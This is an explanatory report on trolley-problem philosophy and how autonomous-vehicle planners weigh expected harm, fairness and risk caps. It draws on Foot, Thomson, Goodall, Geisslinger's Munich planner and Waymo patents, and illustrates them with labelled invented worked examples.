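# Trolley dilemmas and expected-harm planning in autonomous vehicles

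## Trolley cases and how an autonomous vehicle decides

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set places and conditions. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached 14 cities in September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, about 51,000 a day, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). On every ride the software had to choose how close to pass a cyclist, how fast to approach a crossing and how much room to leave the car behind, and each of these choices shifts a small chance of injury from one person to another.

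Very occasionally, an autonomous vehicle may reach a point where every available movement could hurt someone. Philosophers discussed similar choices, known as trolley cases, long before driverless cars reached public roads, and since the mid-2010s people have argued over how these cases bear on driving software. One proposal would make them irrelevant. The vehicle would calculate how much injury each possible movement would probably cause and take the one with the lowest figure, without ever deciding whom to sacrifice.

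### The tram driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot told the best-known early trolley story in passing in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Either act would kill one person and save five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most find the framing appalling.

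Foot's own answer distinguishes the duty not to harm people from the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone on either track, so two duties not to harm conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to harm.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its name and its two best-known versions. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) moved the decision from the driver, who has fainted, to a bystander next to a switch. The bystander can let the trolley hit five workmen or turn it onto a side track, where it will hit one. Thomson thought the bystander was morally permitted to turn it. In the footbridge case, you are standing next to a very heavy man on a bridge over the track, and the only way to stop the trolley before it reaches the five is to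 push him into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

In both of Thomson's cases one person dies and five live, yet turning the trolley seems permissible and pushing the man does not. Philosophers explain this difference in rival ways, some appealing to the man's rights and some to the way the pusher uses him. The judgements themselves are also open to dispute. Thomson came to deny that the bystander may throw the switch, as Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays with the same title.

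Lillehammer also distinguishes two senses of "trolley problem". Specialists use the term for the contrast between two cases with equal harms and opposite verdicts. More loosely, it means any schematic story in which a few people choose among a few actions with fixed results. Writers on autonomous vehicles mostly use the looser sense. Below, a trolley case is a thought experiment in which every option harms someone and the outcome of each option is known.

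Foot knew that last condition was artificial. In real life, she remarked, it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the narrow track would die, because he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram hurtled by. She set the uncertainty aside to test a moral principle, but driving software has to account for it.

### From tracks to roads

The philosopher Jason Millar, then teaching robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, adapted the trolley problem to cars in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his tunnel problem, you are riding in an autonomous car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across, trips in the centre of the lane and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

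Millar thought the problem had no obviously correct answer and was more interested in who should decide. Doctors do not decide for a patient whether to undergo chemotherapy. He argued that the tunnel case is likewise an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, so a designer who fixes the outcome for every customer is being paternalistic in the sense used in medical ethics. He wanted cars to let their users choose in at least some such situations, but admitted that it would be impossible to design a car that asked about everything. The medical comparison is weaker than he suggested, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only their own life, while a passenger who chooses not to swerve into the wall kills a child.

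The tunnel problem is also much simpler than Foot's or Thomson's puzzles, since it has one case instead of two and sets one life against one. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, notes that most of the car examples are, like this one, only loosely based on the trolley literature. He traces how they spread. In 1996 Frances Kamm, one of the main writers on the trolley problem, had already imagined a self-driving ambulance that someone had to program in advance either to rush dying patients to hospital even if that meant running into pedestrians, or never to do so. Around 2015 the philosopher Patrick Lin wrote that the trolley problem might now occur in the real world. Newspapers took up the idea, and a research team then put illustrated car dilemmas to millions of people in a survey called the Moral Machine.

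Philosophers disagree about whether comparing real crashes to trolley cases helps. Nyholm defends the comparison, arguing that even where the two differ, working out the differences is a good way to find what matters in real crashes. This requires knowing what the vehicle's software is doing.

### One planning cycle

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's next movements. It runs in a loop and works from estimates.

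The loop begins with the sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three kinds. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser light, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain and fog. The software combines the sensor data with a stored, detailed map to build a list of objects. It identifies one cluster of measurements as a cyclist and another as a parked van, and gives each object a position and a speed.

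The vehicle must next predict where everything will go. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a research planner at the Technical University of Munich and published its code. The planner uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. A cyclist's predicted position one second from now is therefore an oval patch on the road, with the highest probability in the middle. A more recent planner, by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, also uses bell-shaped distributions and predicts two seconds ahead.

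The Munich planner then generates many candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. One candidate might brake gently in lane, while another might hold speed and drift left. The planner checks and scores each candidate, then sends the best one to the steering and brakes. At the next time step, before the vehicle has gone far along that trajectory, the planner starts again from fresh measurements. In a working vehicle, each cycle takes a fraction of a second.

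An autonomous vehicle makes many small decisions in a row, most of which it can revise, rather than deciding on a crash in a single moment as the tram driver does. If a vehicle ever reaches Millar's tunnel too fast to stop, it chose that speed in earlier passes through its planning loop, on a road where a child might appear.

Commercial systems follow a similar sequence with much larger learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses the sensor data, another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies those trajectories. Waymo trains the driving model partly in simulation, through rewards and penalties for its actions, so the model learns some of the weighing of safety against progress in training, and readers cannot find it in a formula. Even less of that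 weighing is readable in "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software says rivals' growing reliance on these systems introduces risks, though Waymo has an obvious interest in that view. The moral questions are easiest to see in a planner with an explicit formula, such as the one from Munich.

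### Risk, expected harm, cost function and constraint

The planner first estimates how badly a collision would hurt someone. Geisslinger and colleagues use a harm score from 0, for no injury, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. They compute it from the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between them and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. They leave out age, gender and property damage. Mass matters because each party's change in speed depends on the other's share of their combined mass. If an 1,800-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5.

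The risk to one person from one trajectory is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm score. A 2 per cent chance of a collision with a harm score of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01. A 1 per cent chance of the worst possible injury gives the same figure, so a moderate injury and a less likely but more severe one can have the same risk. The probability changes from moment to moment along a trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest risk along the trajectory, while Tolksdorf and colleagues add up the risk over the two seconds and can give later moments less weight.

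Expected harm is the sum of the risks of everyone affected. Suppose an autonomous vehicle with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. A car is approaching in the other lane, and another is following the autonomous vehicle. The figures below are invented, and each is a risk multiplied by 100,000 to make it readable.

| Trajectory | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Driver behind | Expected harm |
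|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 120 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 126 |
| Pass wide | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Stay behind | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Passing wide does less expected harm than passing close, but it makes the passenger's risk and the oncoming driver's risk ten times as high. A trajectory's risk distribution is how its total expected harm is divided among the people on the road. Two trajectories with the same total can have very different distributions.

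A planner that minimized only expected harm would keep the vehicle behind the cyclist all the way to town. One that accepted no risk at all would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Planners therefore use a cost function, a formula that scores each trajectory on several counts, with the lowest score being the best. The one in the Munich planner adds up scores for risk, lost time and discomfort; Tolksdorf and colleagues balance risk against travel efficiency. Suppose staying behind loses five seconds. If the formula adds 10 points for each second lost, staying behind scores 14 plus 50, or 64, and beats passing wide at 90. If it adds 20, staying behind scores 114 and the vehicle pulls out. The greater weight on time raises the cyclist's risk from 6 to 30. Geisslinger and colleagues decline to fix such weights for real use and say that they should come from a social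 consensus among road users.

A constraint is a rule that excludes an option regardless of its score. In the example, a cap of 100 on any one person's risk would rule out passing close, and a solid line down the middle of the road would rule out passing wide, so the vehicle would wait behind the cyclist however long that took. Waymo describes its validation layer as this kind of constraint, a hard backstop that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The Munich planner can exceed its cap, which its designers call the maximum acceptable risk. When no trajectory stays under the cap, the planner picks the best remaining one and ignores time and comfort until an acceptable trajectory is available again.

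### What the dispute is about

That emergency mode is the closest the Munich planner comes to a trolley case. Foot's tram fits into the table: if every probability and every harm score is 1, one track scores five and the other scores one. Geisslinger and colleagues report that an expert group advising the European Commission treats dilemmas in roughly this way, as a limit case of managing risk. But the footbridge case also scores five against one, so a plain sum of harms can't represent the difference most people see between the two cases.

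Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes, actual or expected. A consequentialist who counts only deaths has the same reason to push the man as to turn the trolley. Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they produce the better overall outcome. Thomson expresses this idea with a phrase from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that rights "trump" utilities.

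People disagree about whether an autonomous vehicle's planner can handle every choice on the road by minimising expected harm across predicted or simulated outcomes, without ever settling a trolley case. One view is that it can, because the same calculation covers both emergencies and ordinary overtaking. A second is that the planner should distribute risk fairly, so that no one, especially a pedestrian or cyclist without a vehicle's protection, bears an outsized share to keep the total low. Defenders of trolley cases reply that designers should learn from them because they bring out moral considerations that a sum of harms may miss. A fourth view is that the vehicle should follow traffic law and brake rather than choose among possible victims.

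## The case for minimising expected harm

On this view, the designer of an autonomous vehicle has to decide how to measure harm, but never whom the vehicle should hit. The vehicle would handle Millar's tunnel problem the same way it handles a slow cyclist, by taking the option with the least expected harm. This would turn a moral puzzle that people have never agreed on into an engineering problem on which they can make measurable progress.

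### From trolley problems to risk management

Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, did much of the early work on minimising expected harm. The idea starts from the fact that a car can often choose among several ways of crashing, some much less damaging than others. By contrast, Goodall (2020) notes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, first published in 2014, that a vehicle on a fixed track can avoid a collision in only one dimension, and that for an aircraft every collision is catastrophic.

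Two years later, Goodall (2016) argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that trolley cases were a poor model for that choice because they offer only two options, while a real car has many. In the tunnel, for instance, the car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive. Goodall still thought trolley cases were useful for drawing out people's intuitions and stress-testing a proposed strategy.

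A trolley case also fixes the outcome of each option, whereas almost everything in road safety is probabilistic. Goodall cites crash research in which a drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. The vehicle's perception of the road is uncertain too. It might estimate a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether it should change lanes depends on these risks, which trolley cases leave out.

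Goodall argues that ethical choices on the road are common and mostly undramatic, answering the field's critics, who often object that trolley dilemmas almost never happen. A driver who edges towards oncoming traffic to give a jaywalker more room accepts a little danger to protect a stranger. An autonomous vehicle makes choices like this on every trip, and when software sets them for a whole fleet, any imbalance in risk leads to actual crashes.

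Goodall's alternative comes from fields such as nuclear safety and flood protection, where engineers multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability. A reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected loss of one life. Managers can compare that figure with the cost of a safety improvement if they measure lives and money in the same units. Goodall wanted vehicles to compare manoeuvres by their expected losses.

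He saw two main advantages. The method always recommends an action, whereas a vehicle that follows strict rules can get stuck when they conflict. A rule-following vehicle can also do something dangerous to avoid breaking a rule. His example is a scheme by the engineers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton, in which a vehicle gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. If such a vehicle were about to hit another car, it might speed up for a 1 per cent chance of getting clear rather than brake and accept a minor collision. If the high-speed crash has a harm score of 0.8 and the low-speed one 0.1 (figures invented for this report), speeding up has an expected harm of 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, compared with 0.1 for braking.

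The other advantage is that people can inspect the method and adjust it. After a crash, investigators could trace the vehicle's calculation, and engineers could update a probability or change the weight given to a type of injury.

However, Goodall did not want vehicles simply to minimise total expected harm. He worried that the calculation would shift risk onto people who had never agreed to it. He also doubted that a monetary value of life meant for small risks still applies when death is nearly certain. The US Department of Transportation then valued preventing one death at $9.4 million, but paying that sum doesn't entitle anyone to kill, and rescuers don't use it to decide whether to save trapped miners. He suggested that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

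### The programmer and the bystander

Nyholm and Smids (2016) reached a similar view of trolley cases at about the same time in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. Nyholm later recalled that they learned only afterwards that Goodall had had the same thought. In a scenario resembling a trolley case, Nyholm and Smids imagine a heavy truck that suddenly veers towards an autonomous vehicle carrying five passengers. The vehicle can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian. Nyholm and Smids find three differences between trolley cases and programming a vehicle for accidents.

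Trolley cases differ from accident programming partly in how the decision is made. The bystander at the switch decides alone, in seconds, knowing only a handful of facts. Cars are programmed for accidents in advance, and Nyholm and Smids think that citizens, lawyers, engineers, ethicists and manufacturers should negotiate the programming together, using every consideration they find relevant. They therefore resist Millar's proposal to let owners choose their cars' settings, since cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and less safe.

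Trolley cases also set aside who is to blame and who will face a court, but people immediately ask both questions after a real crash. Nyholm gives the example of a Google car that hit a bus in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to improve its software's predictions of how buses behave.

The remaining difference is how much is known about the outcomes. In the truck case, the vehicle can't determine how heavy the truck's load is, or whether the truck driver will steer back or brake half a second before impact. It can only estimate how slippery the road is and how likely the pedestrian is to step aside. Many people would object to swerving if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, but Nyholm and Smids suggest that many would accept it if the chance were 1 per cent.

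That last observation only partly supports the expected-harm view. If staying in lane would certainly kill all five passengers, swerving leads to fewer expected deaths whether the pedestrian's chance of dying is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. A planner that minimises expected deaths would therefore swerve in both cases, which most people would accept when the risk to the pedestrian is small but many would reject when the death is certain. Defenders of the view can answer that real driving mostly involves small risks, though whether risk and certainty differ morally remains in dispute.

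Nyholm and Smids mention in a footnote that minimising the statistically expected number of deaths may be easier to justify as a plan made in advance than as a standard for judging a driver who had to react in an instant. They don't endorse minimising expected harm themselves, but this is probably the best moral argument for it. Engineers write the software before anyone knows who will be standing where, so they are choosing how many people a fleet will hurt rather than which of two identifiable people to hurt. A plan that hurts more people is hard to defend without some further reason.

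### Google's patents

Google had already patented a method of this kind. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, describe a vehicle that has stopped behind a large truck and can't see the traffic light properly. Moving into the left lane would improve its view but expose it and others to some risk. For each bad event that might follow, the vehicle multiplies the event's risk magnitude by its probability to get a penalty.

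| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the vehicle | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits it | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits it from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| It hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Its camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
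| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties add up to 8 if the vehicle plans to go straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right. The benefit of moving is measured on the same scale. Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100, and moving raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, a gain of 30. A second process that also uses the light adds 15, for a total gain of 45. Subtracting the penalties leaves 37 for a vehicle going straight on, which has good reason to move, and minus 13 for one planning to turn right, which should stay where it is.

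Hitting a pedestrian has 2,000 times the magnitude of spoiling a turn. But each magnitude is multiplied by its probability, and collisions are so unlikely that all four together contribute only 6.5 points, compared with 50 for the spoiled turn. Convenience can therefore decide an ordinary manoeuvre even when injuries are rated far worse.

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, list related patents from 2015 and 2019. Teller and Lombrozo's 2022 patent, with the same title, belongs to Waymo. None of these patents shows what runs in a Waymo vehicle, because a company can patent a method and never use it, and the inventors offer the magnitudes only as examples. Waymo publicly describes its current design as using learned models and a separate checking layer rather than a table of penalties.

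Krügel and Uhl also note that the patents leave open who sets the magnitudes, and that even a utilitarian need not multiply and add in this way. Minimising expected harm is one of several rules for handling risk. For example, a one-in-two chance that one person dies has fewer expected deaths than a one-in-three chance that two people die (0.5 against 0.67), but a greater chance that somebody dies.

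### Brake or swerve

Both the patent's method and the Munich planner minimise harm by scoring the vehicle's options as it drives.

The figures in this example are invented. An empty autonomous vehicle is on its way to collect a passenger when a pedestrian steps into the road ahead, and the planner generates two candidate trajectories.

If the vehicle brakes in its lane, it has a 0.20 probability of hitting the pedestrian. It would be moving slowly by then, so the harm score is 0.30. If it swerves, the probability of hitting the pedestrian falls to 0.02, but the impact would be at a higher speed, with a harm score of 0.60. Swerving also adds a 0.10 probability of hitting a cyclist in the next lane, with a harm score of 0.50.

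| Trajectory | Pedestrian's risk | Cyclist's risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.060 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Swerve | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050 | 0.062 |

Braking has the lower expected harm by only 0.002, so small changes in the estimates can reverse the result. If the probability of hitting the pedestrian while braking is 0.21 instead of 0.20, braking scores 0.063 and the vehicle swerves. It also swerves if the probability of hitting the cyclist is 0.09 instead of 0.10, because swerving then scores 0.057. The result is less sensitive to some other estimates. For example, the pedestrian's harm score in a swerve would have to fall from 0.60 to below 0.50 before swerving scored lower than braking.

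A defender can reply that a mistake adds the least expected harm when the options are nearly tied. If the true probability is 0.21 and the vehicle brakes, it causes only 0.001 more expected harm than it had to. That is a good answer for total expected harm, but the choice still matters a great deal to the two people. The pedestrian's risk is five times as high if the vehicle brakes, and the cyclist is in danger only if it swerves. Two separate problems for the view are whether this is a question of fairness and whether any vehicle can estimate a probability to within one percentage point.

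### Value judgements in the numbers

In this example, the designers' choice of how to measure harm can change what the vehicle does, even when its predictions about the road stay the same. If they count collisions and ignore severity, braking scores 0.20 and swerving 0.12, so swerving is clearly better. If they square each harm score to give severe injuries extra weight, braking scores 0.018 and swerving about 0.032, so braking is clearly better.

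The harm score also contains a judgement about how injuries compare with deaths. If a death scores 1 and an injury scores 0.30, ten such injuries count as much as three deaths. Doctors and crash researchers can measure how often a given impact breaks a leg or kills, but not how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

The choice also depends on whose harm counts. The example leaves out passengers, damage to the vehicle and anyone driving behind. If hard braking also carried a 0.05 probability that a following driver would run into the vehicle, with a harm score of 0.05, the expected harm of braking would rise by 0.0025 to 0.0625, and swerving would have the lower score. Teller and Lombrozo would count still more, including the annoyance of people in other vehicles.

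Designers must also decide which facts about people the vehicle may use. Goodall imagines a vehicle that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If it only maximises safety, it will always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to target the careful rider. Designers could leave helmets out of the calculation, but would then be accepting more expected harm for the sake of fairness.

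Delay raises a different problem because it matters mostly in the routine driving before an emergency. The Department of Transportation recommended valuing travel time at $13.30 per person per hour, alongside its $9.4 million for preventing a death. If a harm score of 1 stands for a death, the gap of 0.002 between braking and swerving is worth $18,800, or about 1,400 hours of one person's time, so no plausible delay would change that choice. But ten seconds of one passenger's time is worth less than four cents, which is equivalent to a chance of about four in a billion of killing someone. A vehicle using these values would accept a ten-second delay only where it reduced the risk by more than that. Its speed when the pedestrian stepped out would therefore depend partly on how it weighed time against the risk of death.

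An engineer who programs a vehicle always to brake takes a position on how to distribute risk among the pedestrian, the cyclist and the driver behind, just as one who programs it to minimise expected harm does. An explicit formula for expected harm at least lets other people identify that position and dispute it.

### Choosing a driver in simulation

Developers can also minimise expected harm before a vehicle reaches the road. They then compare whole driving policies, a policy being everything the software would do in every situation it might meet. They run each candidate through a large number of simulated scenarios, record who gets hurt and how badly, and keep the policy with the lowest average. If w is how often a scenario occurs in real traffic and H is the harm a policy causes in it, they want the policy with the smallest

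average harm = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

At run time, the vehicle has to estimate its chance of hitting the cyclist before it moves. In simulation, developers can instead run the same scene a thousand times with small variations and count how often the cyclist is hit. The finished vehicle then drives in the way that did least harm in the tests, without having to calculate expected harm itself.

In practice, developers usually train a policy rather than pick one from a finished list. They often use reinforcement learning, a method based on rewards and penalties that Waymo uses in simulation. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the familiar formula, collision probability multiplied by estimated harm, to this kind of learning. For every encounter, it calculates one risk for the autonomous vehicle and one for the other road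 user at each moment of the planned trajectory. Choosing a policy and training one can therefore use the same formula, and a developer can do both.

Training a policy has an advantage over scoring trajectories a few seconds at a time. A run-time planner that considers only the people its sensors have detected does not account for a child who could be hidden behind a parked van, unless its designers have told it to allow for hidden pedestrians. A policy trained on thousands of streets where a child occasionally runs out from behind a van can learn to slow down early, because doing so reduced harm later in the run. Much of avoiding a dilemma consists of taking such precautions before one arises.

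### Why nobody gives the driver an answer

The philosophers John Basl and Jeff Behrends think most writers on trolley cases have misunderstood how autonomous vehicle software is developed. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), they criticise what they call Trolley Optimism, the idea that designers should work out the right answer to a trolley case and program vehicles to copy it in similar accidents.

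Machine learning has been compared to training a dog. A trainer can't wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit", so they get the dog to sit, reward it and repeat. Developers likewise choose the training material and the rewards, and the algorithm produces the behaviour. Developers could add dilemmas to the training material, with a preferred response to each, but this would also affect how the vehicle drives in all other situations.

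Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over how to train an autonomous vehicle. One wants to train it only on ordinary driving, since it will hardly ever face an unavoidable crash. The other wants half the training material to consist of such crashes, because getting them right is so important. The first replies that this could make the vehicle worse at ordinary driving and even lead it into more crashes.

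Some invented figures show how the first programmer could be right. Each policy drives the same ten million simulated trips.

| Training | Minor collisions | Unavoidable serious crashes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving only | 300 × 0.1 = 30 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 46 |
| Half on serious crashes | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 55 |

Serious crashes under the second policy do less harm on average (0.5 instead of 0.8), but the policy does more harm overall because it leads to more crashes of both kinds.

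Suppose both programmers accept the lesson many people draw from the bystander at the switch, that one should save as many lives as possible. They might still choose the first policy, even if it would sometimes make the vehicle veer into five people to avoid one. Basl and Behrends say that the programmers would still be applying the principle from the trolley case, but to the decision they face, which is how to design for everything the vehicle will meet. Basl and Behrends endorse neither this principle nor any particular way of training.

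The argument is stronger than the objection that trolley cases leave out uncertainty and legal responsibility. Basl and Behrends point out that anyone can add those to a thought experiment, for example by giving the switch an 80 per cent chance of working. The verdict would still be about one crash, not about a training programme. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly argues that the mathematics behind the vehicles' learning involves many design choices of greater moral importance.

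The result depends heavily on which scenarios developers use and how they weight them. If they started every simulation in the middle of a serious crash, they would see only the averages of 0.8 and 0.5 and choose the policy that does more harm overall. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe a Waymo test that places the software in conflicts started by other road users, where it must take urgent evasive action. The test measures collisions and serious injuries and uses a model of reference behaviour. Its focus on emergencies is reasonable because it can show how well a vehicle responds to them, but to estimate total harm, developers also need to know how often the vehicle gets into emergencies.

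Moving the calculation into training also loses some of the transparency Goodall wanted. He praised risk management, in contrast to machine learning, because investigators could follow its reasoning. They could look up the penalty for a pedestrian in Teller and Lombrozo's table, but with a learned policy they would mostly have to rely on the rewards and the test results.

Training can settle a trolley case that no designer considered. Suppose a simulation happens to include a street where the vehicle must hit either five people or one, and the penalty is the sum of the harm scores of the people hit. The penalty for hitting the five is about five times as large, so training pushes the vehicle towards hitting the one. If the simulations contain no such street, the vehicle's behaviour when it meets one will still depend on what it learned in other situations.

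## The case for distributing risk fairly

Minimising expected harm takes no account of who bears it. Suppose an autonomous vehicle has two options. Under the first, one person has a 50 per cent chance of the worst possible injury, which has a harm score of 1, and another is perfectly safe. Under the second, both have a 50 per cent chance of an injury with a harm score of 0.6. Total expected harm is 0.5 under the first option and 0.6 under the second, so the vehicle would choose the first and put all the danger on one person. Geisslinger (2024) uses this case in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to argue against relying on the total alone. Many people would choose the second option, where the two share the danger and neither can suffer the worst injury.

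People who hold this view still want the vehicle to estimate probabilities and harm scores for everyone nearby, but they object to choosing a plan based only on the total.

Geisslinger also imagines an autonomous vehicle driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right protects the passengers, who would fare badly in a collision with a truck, but it endangers the cyclist. Passengers choose which vehicle to ride in, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to keep a little further from trucks and a little closer to cyclists.

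In 2020, the European Commission's expert group published 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles. According to Geisslinger's summary, one is that designers should redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users, and another is that they should manage dilemmas through principles of risk distribution and "shared ethical principles". The group also wanted people to have real choices about how the vehicles treat them, and a fair system for deciding who is culpable when a vehicle causes harm.

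The Munich planner implements some of these recommendations in code. Geisslinger and colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, and later researchers have used or disputed its formulas.

### From a trajectory to a risk for each person

The planner starts from a reference path, a line along the lanes towards the destination. It describes any position on the road by two numbers, the distance along this line and the distance to one side of it. To generate candidate trajectories, it picks several sideways positions and speeds the vehicle might have in two seconds. It then joins each combination to the vehicle's present position with a smooth curve. Five positions and five speeds give 25 candidates.

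The planner repeats this every tenth of a second. Geisslinger settled on looking two seconds ahead because looking further took more computing time without noticeably improving the driving. One second was too short to assess the risks of overtaking, so the vehicle could get into situations it had not anticipated.

The planner represents each person's predicted positions as a bell-shaped probability distribution and calculates the probability of hitting them by adding up the part that falls inside the vehicle's outline. This accounts for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for the possibility that the sensors have missed someone or put them in the wrong place.

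The harm score comes from two formulas. The first gives the change in speed, Δv, that a collision would cause for one of the two parties:

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the mass and speed of the party whose harm the planner is estimating, m₂ and v₂ are those of the other party, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they collide, and the fraction in front of it makes the lighter party's change in speed larger. The second formula turns the change in speed into a harm score:

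H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

This gives an S-shaped curve that stays low in gentle collisions, climbs steeply and then levels off towards 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from crash records collected by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They fitted one curve for people inside vehicles and a higher one for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. In the raw data, a collision on the driver's side looked worse than the same collision on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers made the two sides equal so that the planner would not treat the passenger's side as the better one to hit.

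H is the probability of an injury rated at least 3 on a six-point medical scale, where 3 means serious. A score of 0.3 means about three in ten people in such a collision would be seriously hurt. A broken thigh bone and a fatal head injury therefore count the same. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against a lifelong disability, but counting them equally is also a value judgement.

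The planner can now give each candidate a row of risks like those in the overtaking table, and it has to choose a row.

### Four levels and a cap

The planner first sorts the candidate trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the vehicle physically cannot drive, such as a turn too tight for its speed. The second contains trajectories that lead to a collision, the third contains those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid ones. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any candidates.

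Geisslinger tested the risk cap in a simulation of a rural road, with a slow scooter ahead and trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a cap, the vehicle overtook the scooter because the penalty for driving so slowly outweighed the risk. He then set the maximum acceptable risk at one in ten million and left everything else unchanged. The vehicle stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking or safe distances.

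Geisslinger and colleagues want society to set the cap, and point out that setting speed limits already involves weighing risk against mobility without putting a number on it. The cap limits how much danger the vehicle may accept in exchange for speed or comfort, but it doesn't determine who should bear the remaining danger.

### Four ways to count the same risks

The risk cost does this by combining four terms. In the formulas below, n is the number of people, R₁ to Rₙ are their risks, and γ is at least 1.

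| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk, B | (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n | A high total |
| Inequality, E | Sum of the differences between every pair of risks / number of pairs | An uneven distribution |
| Worst harm, M | (highest harm score)^γ | The most severe possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, P | r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ | Nothing; the planner subtracts it |

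Each r is a number from 0 to just under 1 for how far that person is responsible for the danger. The planner weights the terms and combines them:

risk cost = w₁B + w₂E + w₃M − (w₁/n)P

The average-risk term is the expected harm from the previous section divided by the number of people. A planner that minimized only this term would choose the lopsided option in the opening example.

Geisslinger shows that the other terms also give bad results when used alone. A planner that minimised only inequality would choose the worst possible injury for two people, with certainty, over a 10 per cent chance of an injury scoring 0.1 for one of them. A planner that considered only the worst harm would choose certain injuries scoring 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50 per cent chance of the worst injury for each person. He combines the terms so that each limits the effect of the others.

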